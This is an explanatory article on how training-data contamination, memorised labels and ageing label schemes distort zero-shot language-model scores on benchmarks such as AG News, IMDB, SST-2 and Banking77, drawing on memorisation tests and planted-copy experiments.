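# How memorised data and ageing labels distort zero-shot language-model scores on classic text benchmarks

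## What a zero-shot score on an old dataset measures

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into categories: news stories by topic, film reviews by whether they praise the film, customer messages by what the customer wants. For decades researchers built classifiers by collecting texts, paying people to label each with the right category, and training a program on the labelled texts. A large language model, which learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, can pick a category for a text from the category names alone, without training on labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and they often measure it on public datasets that are years or decades old.

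A zero-shot score on an old dataset can be too high if the model was trained on the dataset and memorised the answers. It can also be too low if those answers follow rules that are missing from the prompt or have changed since the dataset was labelled. Both errors can affect the same score, and the score alone doesn't show how large each one is.

### From a prompt to a score

In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) defined the task strictly, so that the classifier receives no labelled data for its categories at any point in its development. Earlier work had mostly allowed training on some of the categories and testing on all of them. They chose the stricter version because a conventional classifier stores its categories as numbers and would work just as well if someone shuffled the names, whereas a zero-shot classifier has only the names, and perhaps a short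 description, and must rely on their meaning. In practice, "zero-shot" now means that the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples, and that nobody trained the model on the task. It is harder to tell whether a model trained on much of the web also meets the strict definition, because even its makers may not know.

A zero-shot prompt can be very short. Here is one with an invented news item:

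> Choose the topic that best fits the news item. Answer with one letter.
> A) World, B) Sports, C) Business, D) Sci/Tech
> Item: Chip maker cuts profit forecast as demand for home computers slows.

Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, scored language models on prompts of this kind. The model runs once over the prompt and gives a raw number to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) that could come next. The scoring program ignores all of them except the option letters and turns those into probabilities that add up to one:

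p(k) = exp(v_k) / [exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + exp(v_C) + exp(v_D)]

Here v_k is the raw number for letter k. The model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. With a capable model, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary discards little probability. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* and found that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, put a median of 99.7% of its probability on the permitted answers.

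The program then checks the answer against the gold label, the category that the dataset counts as correct. For the chip maker, the gold label could be C or D, and even a careful human reader who had never seen the dataset couldn't tell which from the prompt. The answer depends on the label scheme, which is the set of categories, their names and the rules for applying them, but the prompt contains only the names.

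The usual summary is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It should be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that always gives the most frequent label. This baseline can be very high when one label is much more common than the others. Deußer and colleagues included a set of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, where the task is to decide whether a clause is void under German law. Only 4.9% are void, so a program that always answers "valid" is right 95.1% of the time. At the ordinary cut-off of 50% probability, Qwen3.8-27B also answered "valid" for every clause and so found none of the void ones.

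Such a result shows up in the F1 score. For a given category, precision is the share of the items the model placed there that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's items that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. On the German clauses, Qwen's F1 is about 0.97 for "valid" and 0 for "void", so its macro-F1 is 0.49 out of a possible 1. Aarab used macro-F1 as the main measure and also reported accuracy.

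### Old datasets, and where their labels came from

Labelling text is expensive, especially when it requires expert knowledge, while public datasets are free and let researchers compare this year's models with those from ten years ago. Aarab pooled 22 public English datasets and ran 38 models on them, giving every model the same label descriptions. The datasets were chosen to vary in task (sentiment, topic, intent and emotion), number of categories (2 to 77) and text length (under 20 tokens to over 250). The instruction-tuned language models in the study had at most about 12 billion parameters, so the results apply to small models rather than the best ones of 2026.

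Five datasets come up again and again in this field.

- AG News (2015) holds news items in four topics. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, took the four largest categories of a web corpus whose 496,835 articles already carried category labels, and kept only each article's title and description.
- IMDB (2011) holds 50,000 film reviews. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, derived the labels from the reviewers' own star ratings: 4 or less out of 10 is negative, 7 or more is positive, and they left out everything between.
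- SST-2 (2013) holds single sentences from film reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, paid three online workers to rate each phrase on a 25-step slider, and tested classifiers on whole sentences with just two labels, positive and negative. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests, later adopted this two-way version.
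- 20 Newsgroups (1990s) holds posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion forums. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes 1,000 posts from each of 20 groups. The label is the group where the post appeared.
- Banking77 (2020) holds 13,083 customer queries to a bank. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, sorted them into 77 intents that in part overlap.

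The majority baseline is 25% on AG News, 50% on IMDB and 5% on 20 Newsgroups, because the makers of all three took equal numbers from each category. That balance is artificial. In the corpus AG News was drawn from, World stories outnumbered Sci/Tech stories by about two to one, according to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015).

Only SST-2 has labels from people hired to rate the sentiment of the text itself on a scale. IMDB's labels come from the star ratings that reviewers gave films, and reviewers could write whatever they liked alongside them. In 20 Newsgroups, the label is the group where the author chose to post, and about 4% of the posts in the archive's version went to more than one group. The IMDB and 20 Newsgroups labels are good records of what people did but less reliable judgments of what a text is about, so a model can interpret a post correctly and still choose the wrong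 group. Cryptic group names such as comp.os.ms-windows.misc make the task harder.

The film sentences show that two kinds of label can differ for nearly the same text without either being wrong. An earlier collection labelled each sentence positive or negative according to the reviewer's overall intention. When Socher and colleagues showed readers the sentences without the surrounding review, the readers rated many of them roughly neutral.

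Current zero-shot scores look odd beside those of much older classifiers that had training data. For each dataset, the table compares the best trained classifier in the paper that introduced it with two models that Deußer and colleagues tested. Jev is a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text.

| Dataset | Best trained classifier in the original paper | Jev, zero-shot (2026) | Qwen3.8-27B, zero-shot (2026) |
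|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.4% (2015) | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| IMDB | 88.9% (2011) | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 85.4% (2013) | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| Banking77 | 93.7% (2020) | 79.7% | 77.4% |

The new models win by 8 to 11 points on sentiment, but on AG News they lose to a 2015 program that counted words and short runs of words. They also lose by 14 points or more on Banking77, where Casanueva and colleagues got 85.2% from a small classifier trained on only ten examples of each intent. The word-counting program's advantage on AG News probably came from its 120,000 labelled training items rather than a better understanding of news. Those items showed where AG News draws the line between Business and Sci/Tech, whereas the new models were given the category names with a one-sentence description. The lack of examples made little difference on film reviews because "positive" and "negative" need little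 explanation.

Some labels in Banking77 are separated by fine distinctions. A message from a customer who has found a lost card and asks whether it still works belongs under "link to existing card", while a message asking for help finding the card belongs under "card lost". This is an annotation convention, a rule that the annotators followed but that readers can't infer from the label's name.

The comparison is rough, partly because trained classifiers can also learn accidental features of a category, such as the habits of a particular news source. For SST-2, the two sets of scores come from different sentences, because the official test labels are not public and Deußer and colleagues used the 872 validation sentences instead. Still, the pattern suggests that on some old datasets a good part of the error comes from the labels rather than from models misreading the text.

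### What a model may have met in training

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items in a model's training data, whether or not it changes the score. Aarab concedes that it may affect all of BTZSC because the datasets are public and few developers fully document their training data. The study avoided models whose developers list these datasets among their training tasks, but this doesn't guard against undisclosed use. Aarab also found that the models ranked largely the same on another collection of classification tasks, but that collection is public too, so the agreement does little to rule out contamination.

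Researchers worried about memorised answers before large language models existed. Maas and colleagues noticed that in an earlier collection of 2,000 film reviews, about half of the test reviews had the same film and label as a review in the training set. A classifier could therefore do well by learning that a certain character's name goes with praise. For IMDB, they put different films in the training and test sets. This prevents the shortcut for a classifier that learns only from the training set, but it offers no protection when a model has been trained on large parts of the web, including the test set.

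How much harm contamination does depends on what was in the model's training data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes between leaks of the raw texts, the annotations and the annotation guidelines. A model may also draw on knowledge of the subject itself, which is not a leak.

The test is meant to measure knowledge of the subject. A model that has learned what chips and profit forecasts are will classify both the invented headline and new headlines more sensibly.

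Label exposure means that the model saw the test texts together with their gold labels. Researchers don't treat the resulting score as evidence of skill. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* describes an experiment as completely invalid if the labels of the evaluation data have leaked. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal of the correct label for at least one test item.

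Researchers disagree about whether text exposure, where the model saw the texts without the labels, counts as contamination. Under the taxonomy's definition, it need not. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a large web corpus for training language models, does count it and warns that it can make zero-shot results misleading, although other researchers had recommended extra training on a task's unlabelled texts as a legitimate way to improve a model. A model that has seen a review without its label has not seen the answer, but it may handle familiar sentences better than the new ones users will bring. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) compared the two kinds of exposure by training small models from scratch, some with only the test texts added and some with the texts, the prompt and the correct answer. *A Survey on Data Contamination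 for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work with a stricter definition, which counts even a reworded or translated test item as contamination.

A model trained on the original web pages, but never on the dataset, can also have been exposed to the labels along with the text. An IMDB review appears on its original page next to the star rating from which the label comes. A Usenet archive sorts posts by group, and the group is the label. For SST-2, the workers' sentence ratings exist only in the dataset and its copies, so a crawl of the original reviews would expose the text and perhaps the critic's overall verdict, but not those ratings.

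Finding a test item's text in a training corpus does not always show whether its label was there too. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched large corpora for the texts of test items but not their labels, because a label can appear as a number in one copy and a word in another. It also notes that texts from single-text tasks such as sentiment analysis may occur naturally in a web corpus, without coming from a dataset.

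Knowledge of the label scheme is the other disputed case. A model may have learned what Banking77's 77 intents are meant to cover from papers, code and web pages about the dataset, without having seen a single test query. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* singles out leaked guidelines as a concern for zero-shot tests in particular, where the prompt is supposed to be the only instruction. Yet nobody would object if a researcher pasted the same guidelines into the prompt. If the model learned the rules in training, the score still measures how well it applies them, but overestimates how well it will handle a company's own categories, which no web page explains. Most people who read a zero-shot score want to predict the latter. There is already evidence that models have memorised material from AG News.

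### How a dataset goes stale

Dataset staleness is the mismatch between an old dataset and present language, facts or category definitions. These do different things to a score.

The simplest change is in language. In a film review from 2011, "sick" probably refers to cruelty on the screen, while in a recent one it may be praise. The old gold label is still right, since it records what the reviewer thought, but a model that has read mostly recent text may misread the review. The reverse problem matters more to a user, because a model that scores well on reviews from 2011 may still misread current ones.

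The facts needed to label a text can change even when its words keep their meaning. 20 Newsgroups has one group for IBM-compatible PC hardware and another for Macintosh hardware. When these posts were written, Macs ran on other companies' chips, so a question about the Intel processor in one's computer pointed to the PC group. Apple began selling Macs with Intel processors in 2006, so for a model trained on a lot of later text, the mention of Intel is weaker evidence for that group. Here too the gold label remains correct, but the model has to apply facts from the 1990s to find it.

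Definition drift, a change over time in what a category is taken to include, makes some gold labels wrong by present standards. Yin and colleagues listed categories that change over time among the difficulties of zero-shot classification, and the labels in a finished dataset stay fixed. A story about an online shop might have been labelled Sci/Tech when buying things on the web was a novelty, but Business now. Where the old and current definitions disagree, a model loses a point each time it correctly applies the current one, so a model that applies it more accurately loses more of these points.

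### An invented example with both errors

In an invented dataset of 1,000 items with two possible labels, annotators today would label 80 items differently because of definition drift. A model agrees with today's definition on 95% of items, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the dataset.

On the 920 items where the old and new labels agree, the model gets 0.95 × 920 = 874 right. On the other 80, it matches the old label only when it gets the new label wrong, which happens 0.05 × 80 = 4 times. It therefore matches 878 of the 1,000 old labels and scores 87.8%, although its accuracy on the new labels is 95%.

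If the same model has memorised the old labels of a random 30% of the items, and gives those labels when tested, it gets all 300 of those items right. It still scores 87.8% on the other 700, getting about 615 right. Its total is about 915, or 91.5%. Memorisation has raised the score by 3.7 points, but the score still understates the model's skill by 3.5 points.

Memorising the labels also makes the model's answers on this dataset slightly worse. About 24 of the 300 memorised labels are wrong by today's definition, and the model now repeats them. Its agreement with that definition over the 1,000 items falls from 95% to 94.1%, while its score rises.

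In general, if s is the agreement with today's definition, d the share of items whose label has changed and m the share memorised, then

score = m + (1 − m) × [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)d]

With 8% of labels changed, quite different models come out level:

| Agreement with today's definition | Items memorised | Score against the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | none | 91.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 91.5% |
| 84.2% | 60% | 91.5% |

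The model in the top row is almost never wrong, and the one in the bottom row gets about one new item in six wrong. If it had memorised 59% of the items, the model with 95% skill would score exactly 95%, but only by coincidence.

A model that applied today's definition perfectly and had memorised nothing would score 92% here. A higher score does not prove that a model memorised answers, because one that had learned the old definition, or inferred it from the style of the texts, could also exceed 92% without having seen any gold labels.

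Running the same test again cannot tell these models apart. Researchers have to either rename or swap the labels, which should stop memorised answers from helping, or test on texts written after the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Neither change corrects labels that have gone out of date, so someone still has to reread the items to fix those.

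## AG News and a folktale collection: what models know about a dataset

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can test whether it has memorised a dataset by giving it the first part of an item and asking for the rest. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in June 2023 could continue some AG News stories almost word for word.

The AG News labels come from a corpus whose articles were already sorted into sections. When a story fits two sections, a model that gives the dataset's label has either learned how this corpus was sorted or guessed correctly.

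### Completing a news story from memory

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets, including AG News and IMDB. They drew ten random items from the training split of each dataset and ten from the test split, or from the validation split where the test labels were not public. They cut each AG News story in two and gave the model the first piece and the gold label.

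Each first piece went into two prompts. The guided prompt includes the name of the dataset and the part the item comes from, with an instruction to finish the item exactly as it appears there. In the general prompt, the instruction is only to write a second piece that goes with the first one and the label. If the dataset was not in the model's training data, its name should help little.

One method scored the answers by their overlap with the real second pieces. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, while BLEURT is a trained model that rates how close they are in meaning. Golchin and Surdeanu called a part of a dataset contaminated if the guided completions scored significantly higher than the general ones.

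On the AG News test stories, GPT-4's average ROUGE-L score rose from 0.16 with the general prompt to 0.37 with the guided one, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Both increases were statistically significant. Yet two human experts who read GPT-3.5's completions found no exact match and at most one close one. This is evidence against Golchin and Surdeanu's argument that, because the prompts differ only in the names, only contamination can explain such a rise. A model that has learned the usual form of AG News items, with the news agency's name near the start and clipped wire-service prose after it, could get closer to the original wording without having memorised the story.

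The other scoring method used GPT-4 as a judge. Given a prompt with one example of an exact match and three of near-exact matches, all chosen by people, GPT-4 judged whether each new completion matched the original. That part of the dataset counted as contaminated if the ten items produced at least one exact match or two near-exact ones.

| Method | Agreement with human experts, GPT-4 | Agreement with human experts, GPT-3.5 |
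|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| ROUGE-L comparison | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| BLEURT comparison | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The judge's reported accuracy of 92% to 100% is how often it agreed with people who read the same completions and applied the same rule. It doesn't measure how often the rule is right about the training data, which OpenAI has not published. Some evidence supports the rule. After Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on AG News items, it reproduced at least one of them exactly. GPT-4 also produced near-exact matches for a set of maths problems that OpenAI had acknowledged using in training.

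By this rule, GPT-4's training data included both parts of AG News. The model reproduced at least one of the ten training stories exactly. For the test stories, which matter more for a benchmark score, the finding depends on near-exact matches, which can be fairly loose. One example in the judge's prompt pairs a sentence about Hotmail raising its storage to 250MB with a completion that gives the same news in different words. A model trained on other reports of the event might have produced that completion without having the original in its training data.

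Ten items is also a very small sample. If exactly two of the ten test stories matched, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all test stories that GPT-4 could complete would run from about 3% to 56%. A clean result is even weaker evidence. On IMDB, only the training reviews met the rule, but if GPT-4 could recite 5% of the test reviews, a random ten would still include none of those about 60% of the time.

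The test also doesn't show whether GPT-4 had memorised the labels, because the prompt supplies them. One example hints that it had. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the start of a training story about oil prices and the stock market. With the correct label, Business, it reproduced the ending exactly, including the phrase "the depth of the summer doldrums". With the label Sci/Tech, it wrote a different ending that was still about stocks. If GPT-4 had been making up an ending to suit the label, the story should have turned towards technology. The wrong label seems instead to have disrupted its recall, as one would expect if GPT-4 had stored the text and label together. But this is a single story, picked as an illustration, and it shows GPT-4 recalling text with the help of a label, while classification needs it to produce the label from the text.

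### Why reciting the text does not give a perfect score

A model that had memorised every AG News label and used what it remembered would score close to 100%. Current models score well below that. Deußer and colleagues got 88.5% from Jev, which is 874 errors on the 7,600 test stories. Qwen3.8-27B scored 86.7% and Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller open-weight model, scored 86.2%, so each made over 1,000 errors. The word-counting classifier from 2015 made fewer than 600.

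A model that can reproduce a story may still misclassify it. The completion prompt includes the dataset's name, the story's label and an instruction to copy the text. An ordinary classification prompt includes none of these, only a question about the story's topic, so the model may classify the story as it would any other. It may also have memorised only the texts without their labels, or only a small part of the dataset.

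Even a model that had memorised some of the labels could score this low. A model that would get 86% of the stories right without memorisation, but had memorised the labels of a random 18% of them, would score 88.5%, the same as Jev. The completion test doesn't show that these three models are contaminated, because it was GPT-4 that reproduced the stories. Deußer and colleagues are cautious about all scores on long-established English benchmarks, mainly because Jev did suspiciously well on mathematics exam questions.

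The labels look like a better explanation for most of the missing points. Qwen has more than three times as many parameters as Gemma and is usually much more accurate. It leads by 20 points on CLINC150, a set of user requests with 151 possible answers, and by 10 on Banking77, but by only half a point on AG News. Models of different ability often score alike on easy datasets because they get nearly everything right, as these two do on SST-2, with about 95%. On AG News they score about the same with more than 13% of the answers still wrong. This suggests that the remaining errors have a cause that better reading doesn't fix.

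Jev's confidence also fits this, though less clearly. On AG News, the gap between the probability Jev gives its answers and the share that are right averages 7.7 percentage points, against 1.9 on IMDB. The largest gap, 27.9 points, is on a dataset whose emotion labels came from hashtags. Jev is overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets where it chooses among options, so on AG News it probably often gives a high probability to an answer that is wrong according to the dataset's labels. If it had treated these stories as borderline, it would have split its probability between two sections. But a model that is overconfident in general would produce much the same results.

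### World, Business and Sci/Tech

Results from older models help show which sections cause the trouble. In *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that fills in missing words. They added a short prompt with a blank to each story. Each of the four labels had one word, and the word with the highest probability of filling the blank determined the model's answer. They averaged the results over 14 prompts.

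They also tried a simple remedy. For each label they collected six short texts: the label itself, three related terms, a dictionary definition and the first sentence of the Wikipedia article. They trained RoBERTa on these texts, without any news stories. The table gives the larger RoBERTa model's F1 score, out of 100, for each section.

| Section | Label words only | After training on label descriptions |
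|---|---|---|
| World | 61.5 | 81.0 |
| Sports | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Business | 63.6 | 74.9 |
| Sci/Tech | 55.0 | 67.8 |

Sports is an easy label because the word means the same thing in AG News as it does elsewhere. "World" means international news in AG News, but the dictionary and Wikipedia define it as the planet and everything on it. Gao and colleagues noticed the mismatch but kept the definition to test how their method would perform in ordinary use. Results for World still improved more than those for any other section, perhaps partly because the descriptions were balanced across the four labels, which would train the model to use all of them.

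Some of RoBERTa's mistakes are understandable. It labelled a story about the number of homeless families in England passing 100,000 as Business. The gold label is World, but the story is world news only to readers outside England. It labelled a story about General Motors and Daimler working together on greener cars as Sci/Tech, where the gold label is Business, and an editor could defend either. But it was plainly wrong to label a report on Kim Jong Il's personality cult as Sports.

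The World label also covers more than foreign affairs. To get a second dataset with the same four labels, Gao and colleagues converted a collection of Yahoo Answers questions and put both "Politics & Government" and "Society & Culture" under World. AG News may well use the label this way, but few people would guess that from the word alone.

These F1 scores come from a small, old model, and the models of 2026 may distribute their errors differently across the sections. The descriptions in their prompts should remove some of the confusion over World. Deußer and colleagues have released every raw response, so anyone can count which sections the new models mix up. Business and Sci/Tech are likely to be among the most often confused, because a description can define each section and still leave it unclear where a story about a technology company belongs.

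The overall scores have changed surprisingly little. After training on the descriptions, RoBERTa reached 85.1% on AG News with the single prompt that had worked best on another dataset. That is about one point below Gemma-4-E4B and three below Jev. The same method gave 92.9% on IMDB, where Jev gets 96.5%. Jev therefore makes half as many errors as RoBERTa on film reviews, but only about a quarter fewer on news.

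Labelled examples from AG News do help on AG News. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method that reached 87.5% after learning from 100 of them, slightly better than Qwen does without any. Part of what a model learns from such examples seems specific to the dataset. When Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 500 AG News stories per section and tested it on the converted Yahoo questions, it did worse than the version trained only on label descriptions.

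### Seventy types of folktale

A model can do well on a dataset it has never seen if it knows the categories from elsewhere. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares prompted models with trained ones on ten tasks from the computational study of literature and culture. In one task, the model reads a folktale and names its type in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, a published catalogue in which folklorists group versions of the same story from different countries. The test covers 70 types, and always choosing the most common one would score 3.3%.

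GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 83.8% right, while the best trained classifier, RoBERTa again, got 61.6%. GPT-4o's prompt contained descriptions of all 70 types and ten examples, so this wasn't strictly a zero-shot test. The examples seem to have mattered little, since GPT-4o scored 85.1% on the development data with one example and 85.4% with ten. The trained classifiers were at a disadvantage, however, because they had only 328 tales to learn from, fewer than five per type. The RoBERTa model also read at most the first 512 tokens of each tale, so it missed the ending of more than half of them.

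Bamman and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o might have memorised the tales. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a web search for the opening words of one tale also brings up its type number.

They checked for memorisation with a fill-in-the-blank test. For each tale, they picked the five words that were least likely given the rest of the collection, blanked out each one in turn, and asked the model to supply it from a context of 25 tokens. They counted a tale as memorised if the model got at least four of the five right. They chose unlikely words because, unlike common words, these are hard to guess without having seen the text.

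GPT-4o had memorised 11.6% of the tales by this measure, or about 38 of 328. Bamman and colleagues then checked whether the model was more likely to name the right type for those tales. The correlation was 0.027, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. That corresponds to GPT-4o being about three percentage points more accurate on the memorised tales than on the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

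With so few memorised tales, though, the study could hardly have found an effect. Bamman and colleagues ran 29 such tests across tasks and models, so they required a p-value below about 0.0017 for each. Even if GPT-4o had got all 38 memorised tales right, the p-value would have been about 0.004, which is too high to count as significant.

Even if GPT-4o got every memorised tale right purely from memory, it must have got about 82% of the others right to reach 83.8% overall, which is still 20 points above RoBERTa. So if the test finds most of the memorised tales, memorised wording can't explain GPT-4o's lead.

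A model could still have memorised the labels in a looser way. Bamman and colleagues point out that their test covers only the texts, not the association between a text and its label, and that this association may be impossible to separate from an understanding of the task. A model might have memorised that the tale of the old father who gives his property to his children is type 982 without retaining any of the tale's rare words. A folklorist would also know the tale's type, so whether this is memorisation or knowledge of folklore is partly a matter of definition.

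Results on the other tasks in the study suggest that knowledge of established categories matters a lot. The table shows five of the ten tasks, including the folktales.

| Task | Majority baseline | Best trained model | GPT-4o | Texts GPT-4o had memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of folktale | 3.3% | 61.6% | 83.8% | 11.6% |
| Genre of fiction | 20.0% | 74.1% | 71.0% | 2.2% |
| Stream of consciousness or not | 50.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 3.0% |
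| "Technological strangeness" or not | 55.6% | 87.9% | 56.4% | 4.0% |
| Recalled, imagined or retold story | 40.5% | 68.2% | 40.8% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o did well on tasks whose categories critics and scholars have written about for decades, but it barely beat the majority baseline on "technological strangeness", a label researchers coined for sentences that introduce new technology in science fiction. Familiarity with the categories can't fully explain the difference, since Mixtral 8x22B did much worse than GPT-4o on folktales but got 76.1% on strangeness with the same kind of prompt.

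The last row covers personal stories by online workers, labelled by whether the writer was recalling a real event, making one up, or retelling a real one months later. GPT-4o had memorised more of these texts than of any others in the study, but it gained almost nothing from this. Remembering a story doesn't help a model classify it if the label depends on how the story came to be written and the model never saw the label.

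Bamman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o labelled tales with the type names replaced by numbers, and asked what set each type apart. It gave several types nearly the same description, and two of them an identical one about supernatural beings and rural settings. GPT-4o could hardly distinguish the types using examples alone, though it sorted tales well when given the descriptions. Describing 70 types at once is harder than naming one, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's score came from the written definitions, whether they were in the prompt or already learned in training.

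The folktale score is a fair estimate of how well a model will sort newly collected tales by the same index, provided they resemble those in the test. AG News is less straightforward because, although its labels are public, no published catalogue lists what belongs in each section, so a model can learn the finer boundaries only from stories that have already been sorted.

### Whether memorised items get better answers

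The folktale study found no clear link between memorising a text and classifying it correctly. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues did find one when they gave GPT-4 the completion test (*Memorization in In-Context Learning*, 2024). They used 200 training items from each of four datasets that GPT-4 appeared to have seen: DBpedia (sorting encyclopedia entries by subject), TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for), and WNLI and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

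They showed GPT-4 between 60% and 80% of each item and asked it for the rest, first without examples and then with 25, 50, 100 and 200 completed items from the same dataset in the prompt. In separate runs, GPT-4 classified the same items with the same numbers of examples.

Without examples, GPT-4 completed 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 200 examples, it completed 24% on RTE and 75% on WNLI. The examples worked almost as well without their labels, except on WNLI, where the same first sentence can belong to several items. A single prompt may bring out only part of what a model has memorised. If so, the test with ten AG News stories and the folktale test both underestimated memorisation.

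However, some of these completions look like good guesses. GPT-4 completed the TREC question "What U.S. state is Mammoth Cave" with "National Park in ?", which counted as an exact match. Any model trained on text about the park could produce that completion, and the examples would have shown it to put a space before the question mark. DBpedia's entries on moths are just as formulaic. More examples make the format easier to imitate, which may explain part of the rise. A model is much less likely to guess the text of a long news story correctly.

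GPT-4 classified items more accurately if it could complete them, at nearly every number of examples in the prompt, including zero. On WNLI, TREC and DBpedia, accuracy and memorisation also rose together as the prompt grew, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. On RTE the correlation was −0.30, because GPT-4 completed more items while its accuracy fell.

Golchin and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation inflates benchmark scores. They may be right, but the correlations are weak evidence. Each correlation uses five points, one for each number of examples, and extra examples can raise accuracy by showing how the labels work. The comparison between individual items is better evidence, since it holds even without examples. But a short, predictable text is probably easier both to complete and to classify, which alone could produce the difference. Measuring how much memorisation adds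 would require comparing a model's answers on the same items with and without training on them.

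## Planted copies: what exposure does to a classification score

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure by putting test items into the training data themselves. They train a model on a corpus that includes a random selection of a benchmark's items, then test it on both the included and the omitted items. A gap too large to be chance must come from the exposure. Each experiment requires training a language model, often from scratch, so most of the models are far smaller than the ones people use in 2026.

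### Remembering a label and profiting from it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, did this with BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. They mixed copies of labelled film-review sentences into English Wikipedia, with each sentence followed by its label, such as "I love it! 1". Most of the experiments used SST-5, which sorts sentences like those in SST-2 into five grades instead of two. The corpus included 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 of 2,000 test sentences. After training BERT on this mixture, they fine-tuned it, training it further on the labelled training sentences to classify sentiment.

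They compared the planted and unplanted test sentences twice. Before fine-tuning, they gave BERT each sentence with a blank in place of the label and measured memorisation as the difference in accuracy between the two groups. After fine-tuning, they measured exploitation as the difference between the groups on the task itself.

The memorisation gap is measured before fine-tuning, so it is closer to what would happen in a zero-shot test. But it probably overstates the effect exposure would have with an ordinary prompt, because the blank is exactly where the label was in the planted copies.

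With 200 copies of each item, the memorisation gap reached 60 percentage points and the exploitation gap almost 40. BERT's training masks only about 15% of the tokens on each pass, so over 200 copies the model had to predict a given label about 30 times. GPT-style models predict every token, so they should need fewer copies. In a side experiment with Google's own BERT, one training pass over ten copies gave an exploitation gap of 2.1 points. Five passes over ten copies gave 6.9 points and one pass over fifty copies gave 7.7, so the total number of exposures seems to matter more than the number of copies in the corpus.

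A model can memorise labels with little or no gain in its classification score. When Magar and Schwartz planted 100 copies in a larger corpus of 600 million tokens, the smaller BERT had a memorisation gap of 15 points but an exploitation gap of less than 1. Copies planted in the first third of training, however, gave an exploitation gap of up to 17 points, larger than the memorisation gap, so fine-tuning revealed something the fill-in test had not detected.

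The larger BERT nearly always memorised more than the smaller one. With more clean text, the smaller model's exploitation gap shrank from between 2 and 6 points towards zero, while the larger model's gap appeared only at 300 million tokens and then grew to between 2 and 4 points.

All these models were poor classifiers. The smaller BERT got 34% to 37% of the unplanted SST-5 sentences right, against 45% for Google's BERT after the same fine-tuning. Memorised labels can raise a weak classifier's score more than a strong one's. Magar and Schwartz saw a sign of this when they repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three worst on unplanted sentences.

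### Texts with and without their labels

Magar and Schwartz always planted the labels along with the texts. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* separates the two, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and one planted copy of each item. The table gives averages over three training runs. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions that the model answers in its own words.

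| Planted in the training data | SST-2 accuracy | SQuAD F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 9.1 |
| Texts only | 54.9% | 9.8 |
| Texts, prompts and answers | 51.0% | 11.5 |

On SST-2, the texts alone seem to help more than the texts with their labels. The paper's explanation is that sentiment classification depends mainly on understanding the text, so prompts and labels may only add noise. But all three models scored below the majority baseline of 55.8%, so their ranking is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

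The ranking isn't stable. In the paper's breakdown by prompt, the model with planted labels is ahead on seven of the ten prompts and averages 52.0%, against 49.8% for the one with texts only. Each planted label also appeared with only one of the ten prompts, so most test questions used a prompt that the model had not seen with that item.

Planting AG News, with or without labels, gave no clear gain, possibly because AG News was already in the web corpus used as clean training data. All the models in this test, including the supposedly clean one, did better than OpenAI's GPT-2 models.

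Comparing a contaminated model with a clean one also doesn't separate the effect of seeing the test items from the effect of extra practice with that kind of text. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* controls for this by training GPT-2 Large further on either the test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset. The other items improved performance about as much as the test items did. The tasks were summarisation and question answering, so the result may not hold for classification.

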